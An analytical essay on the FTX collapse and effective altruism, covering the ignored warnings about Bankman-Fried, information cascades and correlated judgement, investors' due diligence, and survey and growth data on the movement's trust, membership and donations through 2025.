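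A warning can be useful without proving a crime, because a charity can remove a board member or stop praising a donor in public on much weaker evidence than a jury needs. Reports from several former colleagues that someone misleads investors are probably enough to keep him off a board, though not enough to accuse him of theft. Bankman-Fried left the board, but leaders of the movement went on promoting him. In 2022 Elon Musk, who was then buying Twitter, asked MacAskill whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

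### What the people involved said later

None of the three leaders had explained his reaction to the warnings when TIME published its report. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions because Effective Ventures had commissioned an investigation, and Karnofsky did not respond.

A former employee who quit Alameda in 2018 gave a milder account in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*. The writer thought that Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings, and that Alameda would have made more money by buying bitcoin and keeping it. But Bankman-Fried also paid the writer for a stake in the company that they had only discussed, when he could probably have paid nothing. The writer agreed that Alameda's accounts were bad and that this made bad accounts at FTX more likely, but was still surprised by how bad FTX's accounts were, since the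 company had passed an audit and major investors' checks.

MacAskill gave his own version in April 2024. He had heard about the dispute only after it happened, from people who described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and inclined to double down instead of accepting a lower return. He gave several reasons why he had discounted what they said:

- The main investor involved in the dispute had continued to invest in Alameda, though less than before.
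- The people who left had predicted that Alameda would fail. Instead, it and FTX became enormously successful and attracted leading venture capital firms.
- Former critics had come back. During 2022 some of them traded on FTX, advised the Future Fund, accepted its grants or worked as regrantors.

Several people who had left in 2018 or reduced their investment read a draft of this account and told MacAskill that it was accurate. One former employee wrote in 2023 that they had "conceded epistemic defeat" by the time FTX was a success. Saying anything worse about Bankman-Fried than that he was hard to work for would have felt like refusing to learn from a failed prediction.

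Alameda's critics had claimed that Bankman-Fried was unreliable and that the company would fail. When Alameda succeeded, many of them gave up both claims. But its success showed much less about his honesty than about the company's prospects, because dishonest founders can succeed too. If they are as likely as honest ones to build a company that looks successful, success should not change anyone's opinion of a founder's honesty.

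The return of former critics is harder to interpret. One commenter called it meaningless as evidence, because everyone who came back was moving closer to a lot of money. That seems right about people who accepted grants, but less convincing about those who kept a large part of their wealth on FTX. They stood to lose that wealth if the exchange failed, so they at least seem to have believed it was safe.

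Two points remain in dispute. TIME's sources said they had warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried's ethics, while the complaints MacAskill lists are nearly all about competence. Bouscal also recalled that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018. MacAskill said he did not remember threatening anyone, and that the person concerned did not think he had meant to intimidate them. He remembered a heated conversation about a different issue.

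### The Mintz investigation

Shortly after FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda. Jason Halperin, the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, wrote that his team had reviewed tens of thousands of documents, interviewed dozens of witnesses and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud (Halperin, 2023). Ellison, Wang and Singh supported this finding at the criminal trial, where they all testified that only they and Bankman-Fried had known.

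The finding does not settle the dispute over the warnings. TIME had reported that leaders dismissed concerns that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, which they could have done without knowing about any crime. Effective Ventures did not publish the details of the investigation, partly to protect witnesses' confidentiality and its own legal privilege, so readers could not see what Mintz had learned about who heard the warnings and what they did next.

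The investigation also delayed MacAskill's account. He had a post ready in March 2023, but he recalls Mintz telling him that it might resign if he published, because his statements could influence other witnesses. The investigators' concern was reasonable, but it meant that the community waited another year for his account. The community never received the investigators' full account.

Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of Effective Ventures over its handling of FTX and wanted an outside investigation with public results. *We need an independent investigation* quotes her statement, which describes "extensive and significant mistakes" that nobody had addressed, including mistakes by leaders who had seen warning signs about Bankman-Fried.

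### Doubts from before the collapse

A few people were still worried about FTX in 2021. A commenter on MacAskill's post had estimated in November that FTX had a 10% chance per year of losing customers' money, and had lowered this to 5% by the following March. The commenter was thinking of hackers and bad investments, not fraud, and later lost some savings in the bankruptcy. The commenter also knew of warnings that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly, partly to prop up the price of its own tokens. These warnings were much closer to what brought FTX down than anything people had reported in 2018. The commenter passed the concerns on to someone who had forgotten most of them by the time the two discussed them again.

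Most forecasters were optimistic about FTX. In March 2022, users of Metaculus, a site that scores predictions for accuracy, estimated a 1.3% chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year.

No one was responsible for combining what different people knew about Bankman-Fried. In a message that The New Yorker later published, a member of a Slack channel for the movement's leaders warned that he had a very bad reputation in some circles and that it might get much worse. The writer added, "I imagine people working full-time on PR are aware of this". Others assumed that the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism was responsible, but it was short of staff and mostly dealt with conflicts between people.

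The public doubts of spring 2022 were about the effects of the money. In *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, Rosenfeld (2022) warned that generous grants encouraged motivated reasoning, in which people persuade themselves of whatever is convenient. He also thought the grants made the movement more dependent on the judgement of a few grantmakers.

Ben Kuhn was more worried about people who did not share the movement's goals at all. *The biggest risk of free-spending EA is not optics or motivated cognition* (Kuhn, 2022) argued that grift would not stop at a tolerable level. If dishonest people took half of the money, the movement would be half as effective, which might be bearable. But he reasoned that people who care only about their own position tend to rise faster than colleagues who care about the work. They prefer to work with others like themselves and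 hide information that might expose them. Honest people find this unpleasant and leave. Kuhn had already heard of people boasting about how easy it was to get things for free. He also thought exploiting the movement was much easier than proving that someone was doing so.

Kuhn's account of how a dishonest person gains influence fits Bankman-Fried fairly well. But Kuhn was writing about people who wanted grants, and he did not suggest that the donor might be the one deceiving everyone. MacAskill's post on funding that month was mostly about how to spend the money well. In 2025, a commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* thought the conversation had left out whether the donors had obtained their money ethically.

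### Deference, overlapping roles and the cost of criticism

Deference, or relying on someone else's judgement instead of forming one's own, is usually sensible because nobody has time to check everything. When Bankman-Fried described an idea for putting social media posts on a blockchain, his interviewer thought it sounded daft but was reluctant to dismiss it because Bankman-Fried seemed to know much more about the technology. Before advising the Future Fund, MacAskill asked a successful cryptocurrency investor outside the movement about Bankman-Fried, and the investor called him "a god".

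Deference works badly when the people who seem to have checked a donor also work with him. Beckstead and MacAskill held roles at the FTX Foundation while they were trustees of Effective Ventures, and MacAskill was also the movement's best-known advocate. By TIME's count, the Future Fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected to him. These roles were not secret, and grantmakers in a small field often know their grantees. But a charity deciding whether to accept FTX's money might have looked for guidance to Beckstead or MacAskill, who were already helping to give it away. MacAskill may have deferred too. One commenter concluded from his interviews that he had relied on Beckstead to check the donor.

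Old relationships could also make critics easier to dismiss. A senior member of the movement told TIME that some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics from her time at the Centre for Effective Altruism. They may have seen her warning about Bankman-Fried as another personal quarrel.

People disagree about how much Bankman-Fried punished criticism. An early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged people from speaking out, particularly if they hoped to work in it. Someone who had warned others about him said Bankman-Fried had openly threatened to use his influence. But *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* reports that its writer was free to tell applicants why they should not join Alameda and did not have to sign any promise to keep quiet.

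Grantees can have good reason not to criticise a funder even if nobody threatens them. Suppose 100 projects each expect $500,000 from one donor, and someone at one of the projects has doubts about him. If speaking up has a 2% chance of saving every project from losing its grant, the expected benefit is $1 million for the whole group but only $10,000 for the critic's own project. If speaking up also has a 10% chance of costing that project its grant, the expected cost to the project is $50,000. The project therefore does better if the critic says nothing, even though the group as a whole would benefit from the critic speaking up.

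The Future Fund's regrantors judged projects, not the donor, so their work did not provide an independent check on Sam Bankman-Fried. Each respected person who accepted the role also gave others one more reason to trust him.

### How a cascade forms

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can make the same mistake by learning from one another's choices. In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and so stop adding their own evidence.

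Suppose that charities decide one after another whether to accept money from a new donor, who is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each charity has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time. It can also see what the earlier charities decided, but not why. If the evidence on the two sides balances, the charity tosses a coin. Now suppose that the donor is in fact unsound:

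1. The first charity follows its own evidence, so it refuses the money with a probability of 70%.
2. If the second charity's evidence agrees with the first charity's choice, it does the same. If not, it tosses a coin.
3. If both accepted, the third charity accepts too, whatever its own evidence, because two acceptances outweigh one piece of contrary evidence. Every later charity is in the same position. If both refused, everyone else refuses for the same reason.
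4. If one accepted and the other refused, their choices cancel out and the third charity starts afresh.

The first two charities both accept in 19.5% of cases. In 9%, both have misleading evidence, and in the other 10.5%, only the first does, but the second decides by coin toss and also accepts. Both refuse in 59.5% of cases. In the remaining 21%, one accepts and the other refuses, and the process starts again with the same odds. A cascade therefore settles on the wrong answer in 19.5 out of every 79 cases, or about 25%.

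A charity that ignored all the others would be wrong 30% of the time, and even the thousandth charity in line would do only about five percentage points better. If 101 charities instead revealed their private evidence and followed the majority, they would be wrong about once in 77,000 times. A cascade does much worse because later charities copy earlier ones, so their own evidence goes unused. Someone who sees a thousand charities in a row accept the money should therefore be only about 75% sure that the donor is sound, the same as if they had seen just the first two accept.

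New grantees could see that respected organisations had accepted FTX money, but they seldom knew what those organisations had checked. Former Alameda employees gave up their doubts when FTX succeeded and attracted well-known investors. MacAskill then treated their change of mind as a reason to discount what they had told him earlier.

In the model, charities cannot talk to each other, but effective altruists talked constantly, and some shared their doubts. The model also leaves out what a charity gains from accepting a grant. We cannot tell from the record how much people were honestly learning from each other and how much the money influenced them, but both probably mattered. People who are afraid to offend a donor keep their evidence to themselves, so others can judge only by the choices they see.

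A cascade can also end quickly, because it depends on so little evidence. Suppose someone publishes a report that had an 80% chance of judging the donor correctly, and it is unfavourable. An observer who was 75% sure of him should then be only about 43% sure. Charities would go back to accepting or refusing his money based on their own private evidence.

A public account of why half of Alameda's staff had left might have weakened that trust in 2021. But MacAskill thinks pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried would have helped only a little, because so many of the critics had come to believe they were wrong about him. He thinks it would have helped much more to know that FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer.

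### Correlated votes and the jury theorem

The 101 charities do so well in the example because their errors are independent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a general version of this in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and voters err independently, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

Shared evidence removes that guarantee. Suppose that in 30% of cases, all 101 charities rely on the same magazine profile of the donor, which is right 70% of the time, and that in the other cases their evidence is independent. Each charity is still right 70% of the time. But when they all rely on the profile and it is wrong, they are all wrong, so the majority errs in about 9% of cases, about 7,000 times as often as with independent evidence. Adding more charities cannot bring the error rate below 9%.

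A skilled deceiver can do even more damage to a majority vote. Suppose that in four cases out of five, each observer has an 80% chance of judging the donor correctly. In the fifth, the donor misleads observers in the same way, and each has only a 30% chance. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote among 101 observers is now wrong in about 20% of cases, because it almost always fails when the donor is deceptive. In those cases, the vote is less likely to be right than a single observer.

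About 30 of the 101 would still judge the deceptive donor correctly, but the majority would outvote them. Asking the doubters what they had seen would be more useful than a vote. The commenter who had estimated a 10% yearly risk thought that several people had known relevant facts about FTX without realising what those facts meant together.

### Professional investors also missed the fraud

Bankman-Fried deceived many people who had nothing to do with effective altruism. *If Professional Investors Missed This* (Kaufman, 2022) recounts that FTX raised about $2 billion from outside investors. Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, invested about $200 million, and the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan invested about $100 million each. Singapore's state investor, Temasek, also lost its investment. If people had trusted Bankman-Fried mainly because of habits peculiar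 to the movement, these outsiders should have been more suspicious.

Many people inside FTX seem to have been just as unaware. Some employees had much of their life savings in the company or on its exchange. According to ABA Journal's *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management*, the bankruptcy examiner found no evidence that Ryne Miller, the general counsel of FTX's US exchange, knew about the wrongdoing. In the discussion of Kaufman's post, Todd argued that professional traders were a better test than venture capitalists. Traders could lose much of their capital if FTX failed, so they had a strong reason to study its risks, but many still kept their money there.

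All this supports the testimony that only four people knew. People who could hide the fraud from the company's lawyers and its most exposed customers could probably also hide it from a charity.

The investors' trust is weaker evidence than it looks, though. An article in Fortune (2022) argued that they had skipped basic checks. Kuhn pointed out that founders tend to favour investors who decide quickly, so even professionals may look at a popular company only briefly. We also know only about the investors who said yes, since any who examined FTX and declined had little reason to announce it.

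The investors and the movement did not judge Bankman-Fried independently either. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought that effective altruists had trusted him partly because venture capitalists, politicians and journalists did. He compared them to a movement that bases its spending on peer-reviewed research, which cannot repeat every experiment itself and will occasionally depend on a faked study. Another commenter replied that sensible scientists wait for several independent groups to find the same thing before relying on a result. By that standard, the support of several investors who had each been reassured by the others should not have counted as several confirmations.

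Jeff Kaufman, whose pay may have come partly from FTX, accepted that the fraud had not been obvious. He thought FTX's base in the Bahamas and its young founders were reasons to look closely, but not signs that anything was wrong. He objected to the argument that effective altruists could not have done better than Sequoia, because they had far more at stake. A venture capital fund can lose everything it put into half of its companies and still make money, whereas the movement relied on FTX for a large share of its new longtermist funding.

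The movement had also lent Bankman-Fried its reputation, as Kaufman noted. 80,000 Hours had presented him as an example of earning to give when he was a first-year trader. Because the movement had praised him for years, his downfall could leave it worse off than if it had never met him, whereas an investor can lose only what it put in.

Having more to lose gave the charities a good reason to investigate FTX more closely, but it did not make the fraud easier to detect. Sequoia could demand FTX's financial records before it invested. A loose network of charities could not, and nobody had the authority to ask on behalf of all of them. Each charity could still refuse a grant, as Our World in Data did without proof of fraud.

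Effective altruists had some advantages over investors too. Kuhn noted that they knew about the 2018 departures and had years to examine Bankman-Fried, while investors may have had only a short time. Some of them had known him for almost a decade.

Concealment is probably the main reason almost nobody detected the fraud. It does not explain why people who had heard that Bankman-Fried misled investors kept recommending him. Deference, FTX's apparent success and the wish to keep the money are better explanations.

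### Detecting a fraud and planning for a collapse

People could see that FTX might fail without suspecting fraud. 80,000 Hours and MacAskill had both written about the possibility of a crash. Even if the yearly risk of a default on customer funds had stayed at Metaculus's 1.3%, the chance of at least one default in five years would have been about 6%. At the worried commenter's estimate of 10% a year, it would have been 41%. The risk to grantees was higher than either figure, because a fall in cryptocurrency prices could have ended the donations even if FTX's customers lost none of their deposits.

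A commenter on Kaufman's post compared planning for such a loss to wearing a seat belt, which people do without predicting a crash on that trip. Planning would not have reduced the fraud. For that reason, *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute*, which discusses the movement's possible part in the crime, leaves out whether charities should have relied less on future grants.

Suppose a charity has a yearly budget of $1 million and gets half of it from FTX. A reserve of $250,000 could replace the FTX money for six months, which would have been a great help in November 2022, while other funders decided what to do. To hold that reserve, the charity has to postpone $250,000 worth of work while nothing is wrong. The reserve would also need to come from other donors, because FTX's bankrupt estate could demand its grants back.

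The movement could also have asked Bankman-Fried to put more of his fortune into an independent foundation early on. One commenter pointed out that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, held $2.1 billion in a range of stocks in 2018 and could spend it only on charity. A similar foundation would have protected FTX's grantees well against an ordinary crash in cryptocurrency prices. It would have helped much less after a fraud, because FTX's bankruptcy estate could have tried to recover any gifts made to it in the two years before the bankruptcy.

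Planning for a donor's failure can be awkward. One commenter imagined a leading organisation paying for a legal opinion on what would happen to grants if a major donor went bankrupt. Everyone would guess which donor it meant, and if that donor turned out to be a fraudster, the opinion might make it look as if the movement had known. Another commenter replied that getting the opinion would look prudent. A donor who felt distrusted might also give his money elsewhere. The forecaster Nathan Young answered that the movement had probably spent too much time making Bankman-Fried feel respected and too little making sure that he was not committing fraud.

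Routine checks on every large donor would avoid much of this awkwardness, because the questions would not signal suspicion of any one donor. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, written by a former employee, favours checks that happen by default, without waiting for someone to notice a warning sign and convince others of it. A charity could ask, for example, whether the donor's company has a functioning board and a chief financial officer. FTX's answers would not have revealed where its customers' money was, but they would have given charities a good reason not to hire people on the strength of grants that FTX had not yet paid.

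## What happened to trust, membership and donations

A cash reserve can cover the loss of a donor's money for a while, but not the loss of supporters who no longer want to be linked to the movement. The FTX collapse could therefore harm people who had never applied for an FTX grant. A teacher who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities lost no money in November 2022, but she shared the effective altruist label with Bankman-Fried and may have become less keen to recommend the movement to a colleague. Many charities in the movement find donors and staff through such recommendations.

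### What members told surveyors

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement, was already running a survey of effective altruists when FTX fell. In December 2022, it and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) added questions about the crisis. These questions received 1,312 responses, 1,012 from people taking the main survey and 300 from people who had finished it earlier and came back.

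The respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent everyone in the movement. About 80% of those who reached the FTX questions agreed to answer them, close to the 83% who had agreed to optional questions before the crisis, so the subject doesn't seem to have put people off. But people who had already left in disgust probably wouldn't have opened the survey, and those who were angry but still involved might have been especially keen to answer.

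Satisfaction with the community fell by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale, depending on the method. In one comparison, 951 people rated their current satisfaction and, from memory, their satisfaction at the start of November. The current rating was lower for 43%, the same for 53% and higher for 4%. About 30% of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38% said they were less likely to associate with it.

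Ben West, then CEA's interim head, concluded in June 2023 that FTX had not changed attitudes to effective altruism very much. His summary combined members with students and the general public, most of whom had barely heard of the movement. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023), a compilation of evidence from that October, was much more pessimistic and called the 38% figure "alarmingly high". It also quotes a commenter who had only seen such satisfaction scales average between about 7 and 9.5, probably because people who are very unhappy with a voluntary community leave it. The half-point fall is a fifth of that range, so it looks serious, though well short of a collapse.

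The crisis gave 58% of respondents concerns about effective altruism's central organisations and 48% concerns about the leaders of those organisations, but only 25% concerns about the movement's principles. The most engaged members were more worried than others about the leaders and less worried about the principles.

Rethink Priorities surveyed 398 people again between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, after TIME had reported that leaders had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 a year earlier. Respondents remembered being even less satisfied shortly after the collapse, but their memories may not have been accurate. Those whose answers Rethink Priorities could match across the two surveys had given an average rating of 7.4 in 2022, while the ratings they later recalled averaged 6.9.

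Perhaps they were thinking of early 2023, when they knew more about what had happened. In that case, satisfaction reached its lowest point some time after the first survey and then partly recovered. Or they may have misremembered, and satisfaction had kept falling; the data are consistent with both explanations.

FTX was no longer the main complaint. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important reason, while 22% named the way the movement chooses its causes and 20% named its leadership. Some of the complaints about leadership may still have started with FTX.

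The most common change in behaviour that the survey asked about was to stop referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, which about 31% of respondents had done. 15% had stopped promoting EA temporarily, 6% had stopped promoting it permanently, and fewer than 3% had stopped donating. These figures are probably too low, because people who had left EA were unlikely to answer. But they suggest that counting newsletter readers or forum users could exaggerate the loss of useful work, since a researcher who avoids the label may still do the same research.

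### Pledges, subscribers and donors

The October 2023 compilation used public records to find out whether people's behaviour had changed along with their opinions. Several long-running trends broke at about the time FTX failed:

| | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges to Giving What We Can | 2022 rate | about 70% lower in 2023 |
| Net change in newsletter subscribers | +289 a month (June 2020 to November 2022) | −153 a month (December 2022 to September 2023) |
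| Monthly donors to EA Funds, compared with a year earlier | higher in every month since its launch in 2017 | about 10% lower in early 2023, about 20% lower by September |
| Rise in EA Funds donors from November to December | 36% on average over five years | 6% in 2022 |

Giving What We Can gained only 131 new pledges from April to September 2023, or about 22 a month. Donations through EA Funds also fell. They were 23% lower in the first nine months of 2023 than in the same period of 2022, and would have fallen further without some unusually large gifts in September.

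The reported average loss of 153 newsletter subscribers a month is probably too high. Angelina Li, who maintained CEA's data, found that an error had left out about 600 subscribers in September 2023. The compilation's dates suggest that it used the faulty number. If so, the average loss was about 86 a month. Li thought it more accurate to say that the total had been flat since the middle of the year. Even so, the list had stopped growing after more than two years of steady growth.

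Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, thought the compilation overstated the loss. Pledges rise around the New Year and after bursts of publicity, so a comparison depends heavily on which months it includes. But he agreed there had been real damage. His daily figures showed new pledgers and new donors dropping quite sharply in mid-November.

### The measures that held up

80,000 Hours had a much better year. A member of its outreach staff reported that website visits, newsletter sign-ups, podcast listening and applications for career advice dipped in the first half of 2023 and recovered in the third quarter. She thought FTX was probably one important cause of the dip, but noted that the charity had also spent very little on marketing in late 2022. Attendance at the movement's main London conference also rose, although it depends partly on the venue's size.

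Li's report *Estimating EA growth rates* (2023), which covered 14 organisations, found that the movement's reach among newcomers grew by 73% in 2022 and was on course to grow by another 30% in 2023. This looks like a slowdown from an exceptional year. Some of the 2022 growth may have come from people who looked up effective altruism because of the fraud.

Annual totals can also hide a change in trend late in the year, as a commenter on Li's report explained. If a website's monthly visitors rise steadily from 10,000 to 14,000 during 2022, then fall steadily back to 10,000 during 2023, the monthly average is 12,000 in both years. The annual comparison shows no difference, although growth has turned into decline.

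Outsiders seemed mostly unaware of the connection with FTX. Rethink Priorities surveyed university students between November 2022 and February 2023, and only 13 of the 233 who had encountered effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In a survey of the American public soon afterwards, about 1% of the people who knew of the movement mentioned FTX.

The surveys are good evidence that FTX had not become the first thing people associated with effective altruism. They are weaker evidence that people's opinion of the movement had not changed, because the student figure came from answers about what the term meant and where students had first heard it. Someone could think less of the movement because of FTX and still define it without mentioning the exchange. The surveys also provide little information about technology workers and machine learning researchers, who were more likely than the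 average adult to have followed the story and to be recruited.

### Separating the causes

People who accepted that support had fallen could still disagree about why. Several things happened within a few months of one another:

- FTX's money stopped, and many organisations, including CEA, reduced or paused their outreach. The board of Effective Ventures told Giving What We Can to pause its giving-season campaigns as part of its legal response.
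- Publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* was wearing off. The campaign had probably helped raise monthly views of the movement's main homepage from between 10,000 and 20,000 to about 50,000 by October 2022.
- Other scandals followed in early 2023, including sexual misconduct by a senior figure and an old offensive email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Members also argued about the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford.
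- Inflation was high and many donors had lost money on shares or cryptocurrency.
- Some members had lost faith in the movement or its leaders.

The economy doesn't explain the timing very well. According to the compilation, bitcoin had already lost about two-thirds of its value by October 2022, and American inflation had begun to climb in spring 2021, but the number of EA Funds donors began to fall only in December 2022. Losing money also gives donors no obvious reason to spend less time on a discussion forum. But Freeman found that large donations had been shrinking since early 2022, so the economy probably had some effect on the amounts donated.

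Timing is much less help in separating the other causes, because they happened so close together. Many measures fell at once, but some are so closely linked that two of them provide little more evidence than one. For example, readers found the newsletter mainly through the website's introductory essay, so when fewer people opened the essay, fewer could subscribe.

People disagree partly because some are estimating the total damage from FTX and others only the disillusionment it caused. If the board paused a pledge campaign because of FTX, the lost pledges count toward the total damage but not toward disillusionment, since they would have been lost even if no potential pledger thought any worse of the movement. The difference matters because a campaign can restart within weeks, while winning back people who feel betrayed may take years.

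Separate counts of people joining and leaving would help to distinguish a lack of outreach from disillusionment. Suppose that before FTX fell, 600 people a month subscribed to the newsletter and 311 unsubscribed. If only 158 now subscribe and departures stay the same, the list loses 153 people a month, probably because of a lack of outreach. It also loses 153 if 600 still subscribe but 753 unsubscribe, in which case the likely cause is disillusionment.

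The same approach works for donations. EA Funds could check whether existing donors had stopped giving or fewer new ones had arrived, and Giving What We Can could check whether existing pledgers were still keeping their promises. Existing pledgers don't need a campaign to remind them of the movement, so a sudden drop in their giving would suggest disillusionment or hard times. Comparing this with donations to GiveWell would help distinguish the two, because GiveWell's donors faced the same economy but many had weaker ties to the movement. Comparing student groups that lost funding with similar groups that kept it would also be useful.

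Without these data, the most plausible account is that reduced outreach explains much of the fall in newcomers, and that the reluctance of existing members made it worse. Most outsiders had not connected the movement with FTX, so public hostility probably kept few of them away. Freeman noticed that the pledgers and donors who had once been his best advocates had become less willing to recommend pledging, which fits with the 31% of survey respondents who had stopped using the name.

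A return to earlier levels might also have been a worse result than it looked. A commenter on the compilation noted that public interest in AI risk rose greatly in 2023, which should have brought more people to a movement that had worked on the problem for years. He compared effective altruism to a company whose share price stays flat while the rest of its industry rises 35%.

### The recovery in 2025

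CEA's programmes went on shrinking moderately through 2023 and 2024. Some of this was deliberate, since CEA wrote in its strategy for 2025 and 2026 that it had "explicitly deprioritized" growth during 2024. In 2025 it made its first concerted effort to grow the movement since FTX, and the number of people taking part rose by 20–25% at every level of involvement, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* (2026). The individual programmes grew at very different rates:

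| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors who viewed at least three pages of the main website | 31,000 | 40,208 | +30% |
| Newsletter subscribers who clicked on a link | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| People who logged in to the EA Forum | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| Attendees at EA Global, the main conferences | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
| Attendees at EAGx, the regional conferences | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |

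(CEA gives the last increase as 20%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

CEA's total spending rose by only 0.4% on a like-for-like basis, so a larger budget does not explain this growth. The results support the view that a lack of outreach was an important part of the problem. If FTX had damaged effective altruism's reputation too badly for it to attract newcomers, one year of better marketing and more events would probably not have raised participation by a fifth.

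The newsletter passed 60,000 subscribers in mid-2025, according to *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), by the forum's former head, and had nearly 64,000 by the end of January 2026. That was roughly 6,500 fewer than the total of about 70,500 it would have reached if it had kept gaining 289 a month after November 2022. The earlier trend is an uncertain guide. In *Is EA growing?*, a post about the movement's growth up to 2018, someone who worked on the newsletter warned that advertising had driven much of its early growth and that subscriber numbers were a poor measure of natural interest.

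Forum activity has a different weakness as a measure, since controversy can increase it. Activity peaked during the FTX crisis, and the forum's former head found that drama attracts the most engagement and the worst comments. The number of users barely changed in 2025, which may therefore be a better sign than it seems, especially as the forum's staff fell from about five full-time positions to two.

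Pledges at conferences have also picked up. In 2025, people at EA Global and EAGx events made 151 pledges to give 10% of their income, along with 205 trial pledges, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). The total was 76% higher than in 2024, counting each trial pledge as a tenth of a full one, as Giving What We Can does. But people who attend these conferences are already involved, so the increase is weak evidence about whether Giving What We Can has regained its appeal to anyone else.

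It is harder to tell whether trust has recovered. CEA reports much better morale than in 2023 and 2024, but calls its evidence anecdotal. Published results from the 2024 survey of members, such as Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, cover members' priorities among causes rather than trust. The latest satisfaction figures seem to be from the winter of 2023–24.

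Growth figures could hide a loss of trust, because a new participant counts as much as an experienced one who has left. In *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026), a former fund manager at CEA, argues that something like this has happened. The writer knows no long-standing effective altruists who still belong to a local group and only a few who are active on the forum. The writer also thinks CEA has treated FTX too much as a problem of image. Better communication can correct a false impression, but the movement's leaders did support and celebrate Bankman-Fried, so members who trusted them less were at least partly right.

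The objection to the growth figures is sound, although one person's acquaintances are a small sample and experienced people may drift away from local groups because they are busy with their jobs. A survey that followed people who were members in 2022, including those who have since left, would test trust better than another count of conference attendees.

### Public memory and political attacks

Rethink Priorities has continued to measure public opinion through Pulse, a repeated survey of American adults. *Pulse 2024* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) found that 12% of 4,890 respondents claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Based on how people explained effective altruism, the researchers estimated that only 1–2% really knew of it.

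Nine people in that small group alluded to FTX in their explanations. All nine viewed the movement negatively, and they made up more than half of everyone in the group who did. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Elsey and Moss, 2025) reports the next wave, which had about 5,600 respondents in early 2025. People who knew of both FTX and effective altruism gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who knew only of the movement. Elsey cautioned that this gap doesn't mean supporters would turn against the movement if they learned about FTX, because some critics may have heard of effective altruism only through the scandal.

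The share of adults who said they had heard of FTX fell from 19% to 16% between the two survey waves. Most people who knew of effective altruism still viewed it favourably.

Political opponents can attack effective altruism without the public remembering FTX in detail. According to The New Republic, the US Department of Defense set off a feud between the Trump administration and people in the movement when it posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", apparently unprompted. A struggle over AI safety policy followed. The slogan doesn't mention FTX, but the magazine, which is hostile to both sides, makes the connection. It calls Bankman-Fried the movement's most notorious adherent and uses him to argue that effective altruism gives rich people a moral excuse for gathering more wealth and power, though it accepts that this isn't true of all the movement's supporters.

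The effective altruism label still hurts people who had no connection to FTX. A researcher who wants to advise the government on AI may have to answer questions about Bankman-Fried as well as about the movement's policy views. The Centre for Effective Altruism was preparing for *The Altruists*, a Netflix series about FTX that it expected in 2026 and that could remind many viewers of a story they had begun to forget.

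## Attempts to spread the funding after 2022

Within days of FTX's bankruptcy, effective altruists called for more sources of money. Jack Lewars, who ran the pledge charity One for the World, argued in *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding* (2022) that people had known how concentrated the money was but seldom planned for the collapse of one of the two main fortunes. He also wanted more people deciding what to fund. With only one or two major funders, a single rejection can end a project, and grantees may drift toward the funders' opinions.

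In *Proposal*, Murphy (2022) suggested scoring causes by how diverse their funding is. Effective altruists usually compare causes by their importance, neglectedness and how much progress more work would bring, and Murphy wanted to add diversification as a lesser factor. As an illustration, he used a limit of 10% from any one source, so that 90% of the money would remain if the largest funder failed. Fundraisers for a cause with a low score would look for new donors before going back to the biggest one.

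One reader, Larks, objected that a second donor doesn't have to give in advance, since it can step in if the first one fails. Larks conceded that an early gift reassures staff and gives the second donor a reason to check the charity beforehand. Such checks would have helped a lot in November 2022, because the remaining funders had more stranded projects than they could assess quickly.

Another reader, Ofer, warned of the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each act alone, so the most optimistic of them decides what happens. Suppose each funder has an independent 1% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. The project has a 1% chance of getting money if there is one funder, and a 63% chance if there are 100 who don't consult each other. This is a reason for funders to talk to each other before they pay, especially in fields such as AI and pandemics, where a bad project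 could do wide damage.

### More large donors

More large donors would make the movement less dependent on shared money, but reducing a dominant donor's share takes a great deal of new money. A commenter on Murphy's proposal imagined a donor who gives $150 million a year to a cause, 75% of its funding. Other donors would have to give $250 million instead of $50 million to halve that share, and $1.35 billion to reduce it to 10%. The donor could instead give less, but cutting $150 million to $30 million would leave the cause with $80 million instead of $200 million.

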